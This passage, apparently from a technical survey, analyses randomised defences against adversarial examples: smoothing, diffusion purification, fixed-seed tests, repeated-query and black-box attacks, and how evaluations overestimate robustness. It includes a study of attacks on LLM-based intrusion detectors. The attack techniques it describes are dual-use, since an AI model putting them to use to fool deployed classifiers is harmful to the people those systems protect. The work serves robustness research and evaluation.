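Lao and colleagues also compared their method with Gaussian smoothing in stereo matching, where a network estimates how far each point shifts between two cameras' views. The network had no additional robust training. The table shows the average error in pixels under PGD, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

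| L-infinity radius | No defence | Gaussian smoothing | Average over 25 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.83 | 2.69 | 3.76 |
| 0.005 | 63.97 | 11.06 | 17.98 |
| 0.01 | 131.66 | 62.59 | 44.77 |
| 0.02 | 161.70 | 149.00 | 77.59 |

Gaussian smoothing removes 83% of the error at a radius of 0.005 but only 8% at 0.02, so it delays the collapse without preventing it. Between 0.01 and 0.02, the smoothed error rises by 86 pixels and the undefended error by 30, because the undefended network is already performing almost as badly as it can. A comparison that stopped at 0.005 would have made smoothing look much more effective.

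### Detecting network intrusions

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied smoothing to language models that read a description of network traffic and classify the traffic as normal or as a type of attack. An intruder can change some features of the traffic, such as port numbers and packet sizes, but not others, such as how much data a server returns. Li added noise (σ = 0.25 on a normalised scale) only to the features an intruder controls. The models were trained on each example and two noisy copies of it. In use, a model classified 20 noisy copies of each input, and the most common answer became the prediction.

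The table shows the share of correctly classified records that an attack changed. Li appears to have used the same noise-trained model with and without the vote.

| Dataset | L-infinity limit | Attack success without the vote | Attack success with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 19.1% | 8.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 4.7% | 0.0% |

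On CIC-IDS-2018, the vote halves the attack's success rate and makes it vary less with the perturbation limit. But Li created the perturbations to fool a set of decision trees and then used them on the language models. On HIKARI-2021, tripling the limit lowered the success rate to zero, which also suggests that the attack was not finding the worst perturbations. Li reports that attacks on similar language models succeeded more than 60% of the time in a companion study. The low success rates without the vote may mean that training on noise had already removed most of the weakness, or that these attacks transferred poorly from the decision trees.

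Li also describes one model's certified accuracy as degrading gracefully with radius, since it stays above 60% up to a radius of 0.30 before dropping sharply near 0.46. The drop occurs because the number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified, to about 0.46 for 200 copies and σ = 0.25. The curve therefore doesn't show how the classifier behaves beyond that radius.

### The price in clean accuracy

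Heavier noise usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs but allows certificates at larger radii. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Of these three noise levels, only σ = 1.0 gave certificates at a radius of 2.0, for 19% of images.

Training on noise and voting can each cause this loss. As an invented example, take three equally common training inputs on a line, a cat at 0 and dogs at −1 and 1. A network that learns the noisy data perfectly returns, at each point, the class whose noisy copies land there most often. With σ = 0.7, it returns "cat" within about 0.42 of 0, so it labels the clean cat correctly. But only 45% of the cat's noisy copies land in that region, so the vote returns "dog". Once σ exceeds about 0.85, the dogs' noisy copies outnumber the cat's everywhere, and the network never returns "cat", even at 0.

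Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, prove that above a threshold that depends on the training inputs and the noise, a noise-trained model can no longer reproduce every possible labelling of its training data. This restriction makes the model less able to memorise its data and brings its accuracy on new inputs closer to its training accuracy. But if the true labelling is among those it can no longer reproduce, accuracy suffers on both clean and attacked inputs. In experiments with randomly labelled data, they found that more noise brought training and test accuracy closer together but considerably reduced both clean and adversarial accuracy.

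Smoothing does not always reduce clean accuracy much. Li's LLaMA3-8B classified about 84% of clean CIC-IDS-2018 records correctly before training on noise, and its smoothed version classified 82% correctly with σ = 0.25 and 78% with σ = 1.0. Light control noise left ADAPT's clean error almost unchanged on L-GAP and lowered it on rounD. Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing protected the model from overfitting. Averaging predicted paths can also reduce error because mistakes in opposite directions cancel.

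Randomisation can flatten a model's curve by removing most of its accuracy before any attack, so that attacks can reduce it only a little further. A classifier that always returns "cat" has a perfectly flat curve. The table shows a less extreme case, Trajectron++ on rounD with control noise during both training and use (errors in metres).

| Noise level σ | No attack | 0.25 m limit | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
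|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.376 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 1.104 |
| 1 m | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.943 |

With the heavier noise, the error stays nearly constant as the limit grows, but it is higher than with the lighter noise at every point except the largest limit. The two curves cross somewhere between 0.5 and 1 metre, so the heavier noise is the better choice only for someone who expects attacks larger than that.

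Lower clean accuracy can also be worth accepting in return for higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues compared their best adversarially trained smoothed classifier with one from Cohen and colleagues. Theirs had lower clean accuracy (54.6% against 57.2%) but higher certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 1/255 (38.2% against 28.6%), a drop of about 16 points rather than 29.

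### Separating training on noise from averaging at use

The largest gain in the trajectory study combines the effects of two changes, training Trajectron++ on noise and averaging over noisy copies. The errors on rounD at the 0.25-metre limit, with light control noise, show what is missing.

| Training | Single prediction without noise | Average over 20 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 4.989 m | 2.822 m |
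| With noise | Not reported | 0.487 m |

Averaging alone removes a little under half of the error. Training with noise as well removes most of the rest, but the table doesn't show whether averaging is still necessary after that training. If the noise-trained model's error without averaging were also about 0.5 metres, training would explain the whole improvement, whereas an error of 3 metres would mean that averaging was essential.

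Gao and colleagues used the attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed models, and found that noise training alone made classifiers more robust and that smoothing was not effective without it. They conclude that smoothing's vote mainly supplements accuracy and provides the certificate. This fits Delattre and colleagues' finding that noise training makes a network's slope much gentler even before averaging.

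Li's certificates also depend heavily on noise training. With language models trained only on clean records, the smoothed classifier correctly labelled and certified between 14% and 57% of records at an L2 radius of 0.05. Noise training raised this to between 68% and 100%. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, training with the standard two noisy copies per example gave only 4% and 10% for the two models, while four copies gave 76% and 69%.

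More noise training can also make results worse. Going from two copies to four lowered LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%. In the trajectory study, training on light control noise raised ADAPT's smoothed error on rounD from 0.494 to 0.647 metres on clean inputs and from 0.569 to 0.685 metres under the largest attack. Some models hardly need noise training, as when Li smoothed decision-tree classifiers trained without noise and one reached a certified accuracy of 74% on RT-IoT2022.

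A simple control would separate the effect of training on noise from the effect of averaging at use. Researchers would train one model on noise, fix its weights, and measure its accuracy at several attack radii, both with a single answer to each noiseless input and with a vote over many noisy copies. The difference between these two accuracies at each radius would be the effect of averaging. The difference between the single-answer accuracy and that of an ordinarily trained model would be the effect of noise training. Testing the same noise-trained model with one noisy copy per query would show the effect of randomness without a vote.

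The result would depend on the attacks. Each version needs an attack designed for it, and the attack on the vote must use enough noisy copies at each step. Trying both attacks on both versions, and counting an input as an error if either succeeds, would be safer. For example, in Lao and colleagues' results, an attack that ignored their defence found more errors than weaker attacks that took account of it. Li's comparison with and without the vote comes closest to this control, but it used perturbations designed for neither version.

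Training may be able to replace the vote. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) trained a network to produce the averaged scores directly, in a single pass without random draws. On CIFAR-10, the paper compared this network with two sampled smoothed classifiers, one with an ordinary noise-trained base and one trained by Salman and colleagues' method. It attacked the sampled models using 100 noisy copies per step and measured the L2 distance needed to cause an error. The single-pass network was more robust on every measure except the average distance under PGD.

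## How much robustness remains when the random draws are fixed

Fixing a defence's random seed directly tests whether unpredictability matters, because the attacker can work on exactly the model that will classify the input. If accuracy under attack stays the same, unpredictability contributed nothing. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the hidden draws may prevent errors or only make them harder to find.

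### Fixing the noise in a vote

Lucas and colleagues ran this test on a sampled smoothed classifier for CIFAR-10. They attacked it with PGD, first with fresh noise for every prediction and then with the same noise throughout. With about five or more noisy copies per prediction, the two versions were equally accurate under attack. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining the classifier's outputs at several points near the input, and that the randomness of the noise adds nothing.

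This is unsurprising for a large vote, because the vote share over 100 copies hardly depends on which copies the defence drew, so an attacker learns very little from knowing them. With only five copies, an attacker who knows the noise could in principle fit a perturbation to those particular copies, and Lucas and colleagues note that the usual certificate no longer applies. PGD gained no measurable advantage from knowing the noise, though a stronger attack might.

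They found the same with a defence built on an energy-based model, a network that classifies an image and scores how closely it resembles the training data. The defence adds random noise to the image, changes it in small steps to improve its score, and then classifies the result. Fixing the initial noise left accuracy almost unchanged at four perturbation sizes, even when the defence used only one noisy copy of the image.

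### Defences with too little randomness

Some defences vary so little from draw to draw that an attacker can ignore the randomness. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-attacked five defences that other researchers had broken with EOT, this time using one draw per step. Random resizing and padding, Xie and colleagues' early defence, failed on every image after 200 gradient computations, where the EOT attack had used 30,000. Stochastic activation pruning failed on every image after 500, compared with 5,000. Against the other three defences, the simpler attack succeeded between 96.1% and 99.0% of the time.

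An ordinary attack can do this because it takes many small steps, each with a new draw, which averages over the randomness. Averaging several draws at each step begins to help when the draws differ more. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that used Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, trying to make it predict chosen wrong labels. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, they succeeded 40.3% of the time using 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one draw each.

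They also argue that random changes to the input can appear to add robustness simply by causing errors. In their example, the input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for one class and on 1 for the other. The classifier uses only the number's sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to the input before classification. The table shows the results of their formulas when this random number has standard deviation 1 and an attacker can move the input by 0.5.

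| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained for it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many shifts, after retraining | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The random shift lowers the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, as the middle column shows. It looks like an improvement in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. Retraining recovers some of the lost accuracy, and the vote restores the original classifier exactly. Hiding the draw cannot help here, for the same reason that mixing models with parallel boundaries cannot.

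The same measure affects their experiments on real networks. They tested BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations to each image, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The pattern was similar but milder with Gaussian noise. These success rates count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a low rate before fine-tuning does not imply high accuracy under attack. The results are therefore compatible with the earlier evidence that training on noise makes smoothed classifiers more robust.

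### How diffusion purification works

Fixing the draws has a much larger effect on diffusion purification. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Diffusion purification uses the end of this process as a filter in front of an ordinary classifier. A forward stage first mixes the input x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

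$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon.$$

As the number of steps t increases, ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0, so more steps mean more noise and less of the picture. A reverse stage then removes the noise step by step and, in most versions, adds a little fresh noise at each step. For CIFAR-10, a common choice is 100 steps forward and 100 back, out of the 1,000 that the model learned. The classifier receives one purified picture per query, so the whole system is a noise-injection classifier, not a smoothed one.

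Too little noise may leave the perturbation intact, while too much can destroy the information that identifies the class. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the second problem with data in two clusters, centred on −1 and 1. Noise can move a sample from the cluster at 1 so far that the reverse stage places it in the cluster at −1, so the purifier returns a convincing example of the wrong class.

The paper that introduced DiffPure, the best-known version, suggested that purification recovers the clean image. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that it moves the image further from the clean original. Attacked CIFAR-10 images were at an average L2 distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 afterwards. Purification had almost the same effect on images with random changes of the same size.

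Liu and Wei found that purification does make attacked images as a group more like clean images, as had been suggested, but that this resemblance did not predict robustness. They tested a purifier that skips the forward stage, and compared its output with clean images using FID, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. When they increased the number of steps from 20 to 150, the purified images became less like the clean ones, yet accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

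### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

Liu and Wei fixed the noise in both stages, so the attack and the test used the same draws. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and also revealed the noise from one stage at a time. Both teams used DDPM, a standard diffusion model, on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and classifiers of the same design. Without purification, such a classifier has 0% accuracy under attack.

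In the table, the small-step results are from Liu and Wei, and the large-step results are from Liu and colleagues. The averaging attacks used 15 draws per small step and 10 per large step.

| Attack | 40 small steps | 20 large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise hidden, one draw per step | 71.9% | 60.25% |
| Noise hidden, averaging over draws (EOT) | 59.3% | 47.27% |
| Forward noise known | Not tested | 45.41% |
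| Reverse noise known | Not tested | 35.25% |
| All noise known | 23.7% | 16.80% |

Clean accuracy was about 86% in both studies, whether or not the noise was fixed. Liu and Wei also attacked a purifier on 200 ImageNet images at a radius of 4/255, using approximate gradients to save computation. Accuracy under this attack was 63.7% without averaging, 59.0% with averaging and 29.5% with the noise fixed.

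Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of the defence's robustness. Revealing only the forward noise to the attacker made little difference because the reverse stage remained unpredictable. With DDIM, a variant whose reverse stage adds no noise, revealing the forward noise removed nearly all the robustness.

Step size probably explains much of the difference between the two columns. Liu and Wei moved each colour value by about 0.27/255 per step, so 40 steps could cover 10.7/255 if they all went the same way. That is only slightly more than the 8/255 limit, and steps that follow changing noise partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues used steps of 2/255, which can reach the limit in four steps.

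Liu and Wei divide measured accuracy into the part that survives when the noise is fixed and a remainder:

$$\text{accuracy with hidden noise}=\text{accuracy with known noise}+\text{remainder}.$$

In their results, the remainder is 48.2 percentage points for the attack without averaging and 35.6 points for EOT. For Liu and colleagues, the figures are 43.5 and 30.5 points. When they strengthened EOT to 200 steps with 20 draws per step, accuracy with hidden noise fell to 41.02%, which reduces the remainder to 24.2 points. At least some of the original remainder therefore came from errors that the weaker attacks had missed.

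### Why some robustness survives

With the noise fixed, the purifier is deterministic, but it still raises accuracy under attack from zero to about 20%. Liu and Wei attribute this gain to compression. They made many random changes to a picture, each of L2 length about 1.0, and purified every version with the same noise. The results lay about 0.24 from their common centre. When they purified a single unchanged picture with different noise each time, the results lay an average of 3.28 from their centre.

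They define the compression rate for a small change η to a picture x as

$$\frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

where f is the purifier with its noise fixed. At a rate of 0.231, an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier as if it had a size of about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei could therefore predict the purifier's accuracy under attack from the share of purified pictures whose breaking points lay beyond the reduced size.

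| Purifier, 100 steps | Average compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM, reverse stage only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the purifiers correctly but are too high for two of them. This may be because the compression rate describes random changes, and an attacker can look for changes that the purifier compresses less.

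Liu and Wei trace the compression to the reverse stage, which pulls pictures towards ones that are more probable under the diffusion model. They illustrate this with data that follow a bell curve in each direction. A step of size h towards more likely data multiplies a deviation by 1 − h/s², where s is the standard deviation of the data in that direction. With h = 0.001, a deviation in a direction where s = 0.1 shrinks by 10% per step and almost vanishes after 100 steps. Where s = 1, the same 100 steps shrink a deviation by only about 10% in total.

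Real images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. The purifier therefore removes changes that make a picture look unnatural, but keeps changes that turn it into another plausible picture. This protection doesn't depend on taking a vote over many random draws or keeping the draws secret from the attacker.

Training can also improve the purifier itself. Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations along with ordinary noise. This raised accuracy under EOT from 47.27% to 51.46%, and also raised it when the attacker knew all the random noise.

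### Why an earlier test found a smaller drop

Lucas and colleagues had also tested DiffPure with fixed noise, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fully random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns. Three patterns were enough to match the fully random version. Since the version with one pattern kept about three-quarters of the fully random version's accuracy, they attributed most of the robustness to the denoising.

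The attack was probably too weak to support this conclusion. Liu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 89.26% for DiffPure, so an accuracy of 88% under attack means that the attack barely lowered the random version's accuracy. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% accuracy under attack at a radius of 8/255, and Liu and colleagues reduced this to 55.96% with exact gradients and EOT. Lucas and colleagues do not state the perturbation size for their test. They used DiffPure's published code, and according to Liu and Wei, the gradient approximations in the original work weakened the attacks.

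The results with alternating patterns also suggest that the attack missed errors. Suppose accuracy under attack is 67% with either of two patterns alone, and an attacker targets only one of them. The defence would be right about 67% of the time when it used that pattern and at most about 89% of the time when it used the other, so its average accuracy would be at most about 78%. In the experiment, accuracy under attack was 83%. With three patterns, the same strategy would leave an accuracy of at most about 82%, compared with the reported 88%.

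Lucas and colleagues may also have fixed only part of the randomness. They describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random component, but the reverse stage also adds noise. If their fixed seed did not control that noise, the attacker still faced an unpredictable defence. When Liu and colleagues revealed only the noise added at the start to the attacker, accuracy fell by less than two points.

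Evaluation software can add to the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the version of AutoAttack intended for random defences accepted a perturbation as successful after a single wrong answer, even if that answer was due to chance in one draw. They changed it to test each perturbation 20 times and keep the most effective one. With this change, the measured accuracy of DDPM purification fell from 57.81% to 46.88%.

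This does not contradict what Lucas and colleagues found about smoothing, because a smoothed classifier takes a vote over its random draws. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging over noise may smooth the loss, but a single noisy run does not necessarily do so.

### A real gain or an incomplete search

Liu and Wei describe the whole remainder as gradient masking. Their main evidence is that attacks made for different draws have little in common. Perturbations made for two different noise draws had an average correlation of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. An EOT perturbation had an average correlation of 0.17 with the one made for a particular draw. When they made perturbations for one fixed draw and tested them on another, the purifier was still 77.4% accurate.

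They explain the effect by treating the boundary as flat. If a perturbation of length ε has a correlation of ρ with the direction straight towards the boundary, it moves the input only ρε in that direction. An attack with a correlation of 0.17 therefore makes 17% of the progress it would make if the attacker knew the draw. Liu and Wei found that the remaining robustness shrank as the correlation rose, although none of their attacks on hidden noise exceeded a correlation of about 0.2.

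Yet low correlation does not prove that the attack is failing. If different draws have different weaknesses, even a perfect attacker has to compromise between them. If many perturbations of equal length have a correlation of 0.08 between each pair, their average has a correlation of only roughly √0.08, or 0.28, with any one of them, and using more draws does not raise it.

Däubener and Fischer, in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, make a more general version of this argument. They study networks that average their scores over one set of random draws, while the attacker computes a perturbation from another set. For flat boundaries, the attack fails if

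$$\frac{\text{lead of the correct class}}{\text{slope of the lead}\times\cos\theta}>\text{length of the perturbation},$$

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which the network's lead falls fastest. If cos θ is zero or negative, no perturbation in that direction can succeed. More draws give the attacker a steadier estimate of the average direction, which usually makes the angle smaller. The angle does not shrink to zero as long as the network's own draws still vary. In their experiments on small images, attacks became stronger as the number of draws rose from 1 to 100 or more, but the angle remained.

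Däubener and Fischer found that using more draws for the prediction made little difference to accuracy under attack. For one CIFAR-10 network that randomly switches off some of its units, accuracy was 47.2% with one draw and 47.0% with 100. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for five of the six networks they tested and rose by about three points for the sixth. They explain that averaging brings the network's steepest direction closer to the attacker's but also makes the slope gentler, and the two effects cancel. This fits the earlier result that smoothing does not help against a straight boundary. The tests used a single-step attack, so they do not show how the networks would perform against a stronger one.

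The fixed-seed test cannot show how much robustness comes from hiding the draw. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defence chooses one of ten draws at random, and that each draw can be fooled by some perturbation. Accuracy is then 0% when the attacker knows the draw. If no perturbation fools more than one draw, hiding the draw raises true accuracy to 90%, and the whole improvement is a matching penny gap. If one hard-to-find perturbation fools nine of the ten draws, true accuracy is only 10%, but an evaluation whose attack misses that perturbation could still measure 90%.

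To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to attack many known draws at once. They would choose, say, 100 draws, search for the one perturbation per image that fools the most draws, and then test it on fresh ones. Accuracy on the fresh draws is an upper bound on the defence's true accuracy, apart from sampling error. If the search were perfect, accuracy on the original draws would on average be a lower bound, because the attacker can fit the perturbation to them. The two figures should converge as the number of draws grows. If they settle well above the accuracy with one known draw, the difference is a real benefit of hiding the noise. If they settle close to it, the remainder came from failed attacks.

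The search should count how many draws give the wrong answer, because following the average gradient alone can miss perturbations that fool some members of a randomised ensemble, as Dbouk and Shanbhag showed. The search should also start from perturbations that work against individual draws, and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.

Liu and colleagues came close to this measurement when they made one perturbation against 128 known noise draws. It increased the classifier's loss much less than a perturbation made for one known draw did. They take this as evidence that no single direction works against every draw and that randomness brings a real improvement. However, they took only one gradient step, using the average gradient, and measured loss on 128 images without counting wrong answers. A longer search might find a perturbation that fools the classifier on many more draws.

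For DDPM purification at 8/255, accuracy was 41.02% under the strongest attack on hidden noise and 16.80% under the attack on known noise. If the attack on known noise found nearly every error, the true benefit of hiding the noise is between zero and about 24 percentage points. Adding noise to the reverse stage of DiffPure raised its accuracy under EOT from 55.96% to 59.77%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. The increase under EOT could also be a real benefit or a failure of the attack, because extra noise can make the weaknesses differ more between draws or only make the gradients harder to estimate.

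## What repeated attempts and limited access change

Most of the attackers described so far had white-box access, and their success depended on a single answer to the perturbed input or on the average over many draws. Randomness looks like a weaker defence if attackers can try again after a failure, and a stronger one if they can only send inputs and see outputs.

### When one error is enough

Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who knows nothing about the model, needs only one wrong answer, and can resend the same input until one occurs. If a randomised classifier answers correctly with probability p, and its draws are independent, it gives N correct answers in a row with probability p^N. With p = 0.95, this is 0.60 for ten answers and 0.08 for fifty. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resending the input does not help the attacker.

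Lucas and colleagues state that, for every input, the randomised classifier is no more likely to survive N attempts than its fixed-seed version. This is not true of every input. If the fixed noise happens to cause an error on a picture, the fixed-seed version gets that picture wrong on every attempt, while the randomised version may still survive ten. The comparison does hold on average over inputs and over the choice of seed:

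$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(x)^N\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected accuracy of the fixed-seed version. Suppose p is 0.95 for each of 1,000 pictures. The fixed-seed version gets about 950 right however often the attacker tries. The randomised version gets about 600 right on all of ten attempts, and about 77 right on all of fifty.

A vote over many noisy copies reduces the problem, because it moves most values of p close to 0 or 1. To test how much this helps, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, with no adversarial perturbation, and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. Even with 100 copies per vote, the accuracy of the randomised votes fell below that of votes with fixed noise as the number of attempts grew.

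The errors at 100 copies must come from pictures on which the vote is close. If the base classifier labels only 55% of a picture's noisy copies correctly, there is only an 18% chance that ten votes of 101 copies each will all be correct. An attacker who can also perturb the picture can make the vote close on more pictures.

Repetition also removes the advantage of a randomised ensemble. In a game of matching pennies with two models, choosing a model at random with equal probability stops half of single attempts. But an attacker who sends a perturbation that fools one model ten times has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing every time. With unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds on every input where some perturbation fools at least one model, so the ensemble is no more robust than its least robust member.

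### Where each measure fits

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues discuss this kind of attacker but measure expected accuracy instead, which over many queries becomes the share of right answers.

Expected accuracy is the right measure if one error among many answers does little harm. For example, a camera system might count lorries on a motorway to help plan repairs. Anyone who wants to distort the count has to cause many errors, so a defence that stops half of them halves the distortion. But one wrong answer from a face-recognition lock can open the door, so the relevant measure for the lock is the chance that it answers correctly on every attempt it allows.

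Some systems cannot limit the number of attempts. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) contrasts logins, where the defender can block someone after about ten failures, with spam and phishing filters that keep no record of earlier attempts.

### Diffusion purification over several runs

Diffusion purification normally purifies each input once. Kassis and colleagues attacked it on 256 CIFAR-10 images for up to 100 steps, and ran the purifier ten times after each step. Under their stricter test, the attack succeeded if any of the ten runs led to a wrong answer, while under a majority vote it succeeded only if the most common answer was wrong.

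The table gives accuracy under their standard white-box attack, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. For ImageNet, they used eight runs instead of ten. GDMP is a purifier that uses the original input to guide noise removal.

| Purifier and classifier | Dataset | No run may fail | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
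| GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 20.70% | 32.83% |

The vote recovers part of the lost accuracy in every row, although the CIFAR-10 figures are based on 256 pictures and are uncertain by up to about six percentage points either way. The stricter test is also harsher than sending one perturbation ten times, because it checks ten runs after every step and stops at the first error. A 100-step attack therefore has up to 1,000 chances to produce an error.

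Kassis and colleagues also ran a test closer to plain resubmission, purifying only the final perturbed picture, 20 times. With a smaller classifier and against a 20-step attack, DiffPure classified 30.86% of pictures correctly in all 20 runs. In a separate test with a single run per picture, its accuracy was 48.05%. DiffPure must therefore be right nearly every time on some pictures and much less often on others, because if every picture had a 48% chance of being classified correctly on each run, almost none would be right in all 20.

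Taking a majority vote over more runs does not help a purifier if most of its runs lead to the wrong label. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported accuracies of about 92% under attack. Using corrected gradients and 128 runs, Kassis and colleagues measured majority-vote accuracies of 25.78% and 27.73% for two classifiers. The accuracies fell to 2.73% and 4.3% when every run had to be correct.

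In their strongest test, Kassis and colleagues replaced the L-infinity limit with a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. On CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 runs, accuracy was at most 3.13% for DiffPure and 0.39% for GDMP. On ImageNet, it was at most 0.39% for either purifier. The test shows that robustness measured within the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 does not extend to other changes that are hard to see. It does not show that voting fails within that limit, because these perturbations can change individual pixels by more than 8/255.

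### How noise misleads a black-box search

A black-box attacker cannot calculate a gradient and has to infer it from the model's outputs. Score-based attacks use the model's score for each class, while label-only attacks use only the predicted label. A typical score-based attack makes a small random change to the input, called a probe here, and checks whether the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk.

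Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied what happens if the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to every query. Let f be the lead of the right class, u the random direction of the probe and μ its size. The attacker wants to know f(x + μu) − f(x), but observes

$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2),$$

where ν is the size of the defender's noise and v₁ and v₂ are separate draws. The probe changes the lead by an amount roughly proportional to μ, and the noise changes it by an amount roughly proportional to ν. If ν is much larger than μ, the observed difference says little about the probe. A white-box attacker avoids this problem by calculating the gradient for one draw at a time.

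*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, by Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), analyses how often noise makes the attacker accept a harmful change or reject a useful one. If the lead changes linearly with the input, their analysis implies an error probability of

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\,\rho\Big).$$

Here ρ compares how steeply the lead changes at the layer that receives the noise with how steeply it changes at the input. For noise added to the input, ρ is 1. The attacker then misjudges about 4% of probes if the noise is a tenth of the probe's size, 30% if they are equal and 48% if the noise is ten times the probe's size. As the noise grows further, the error rate approaches 50%, the same as random guessing.

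Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to hidden layers, where they found it could mislead attackers more for the same loss of clean accuracy. They tested this on ImageNet against Square Attack, a strong score-based method, with 10,000 queries per image. The attack reduced the DeiT network's accuracy from 82.00% to 0% without noise, and from 80.80% to 69.1% with it. VGG19, an older network, gained less, reaching at most 22.2% accuracy under attack.

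### What the attacker can recover

An attacker can respond with larger probes, but these measure the slope near the input less accurately. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues found that probes five times as large raised the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%. Larger probes can still help against weak noise. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even a little noise neutralised most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues argue that this overestimates the noise's effect, because one attack almost never failed once its probes were as large as the noise.

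The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing people from copying a model through its answers, notes that repetition can undo any defence that draws new noise for each query. Averaging M answers divides the noise by √M but takes M times as many queries. For noise twice the size of the probe, averaging ten answers lowers the probability of misjudging a probe from 39% to 23%.

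Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier, ResNet-50, under Square Attack. Without noise, its accuracy was 0.8% after 1,000 queries.

| Answers averaged | Total queries | Accuracy, noise on the input | Accuracy, noise in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 42.0% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 13.3% | 21.1% |

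Averaging helps this attacker even without extra queries, and a tenfold increase in queries removes much of the remaining protection. But averaging does not help every attack. In Qin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, an attack called NES failed more often with ten answers averaged (78.1%) than without averaging (76.2%), because the same 10,000 queries then allowed fewer steps.

Noise protects a model better when the model is already robust. Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's probe size and number of repeats, then tested Square Attack on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 0.05, about 13/255. The attack failed 2% of the time against an ordinary network and 11.6% when that network used noise. Against an adversarially trained network, it failed 49.9% of the time without noise and 73.0% with noise. The noise lowered the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 89.48% to 87.40%.

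These benefits depend on a single chance error not counting as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's average output favours a wrong class. If one error is enough, the attacker gets thousands of attempts just by running the search. Noise that causes an error on 1% of queries will almost certainly cause at least one error in 1,000 queries.

*ADS-C* fixes the noise for each distinct input, so an attacker learns nothing new by sending the same input again and averaging the answers. The drawback is that an input misclassified once is misclassified every time. An attacker might also get around the fixed noise by changing one pixel slightly, which would produce a new noise draw.

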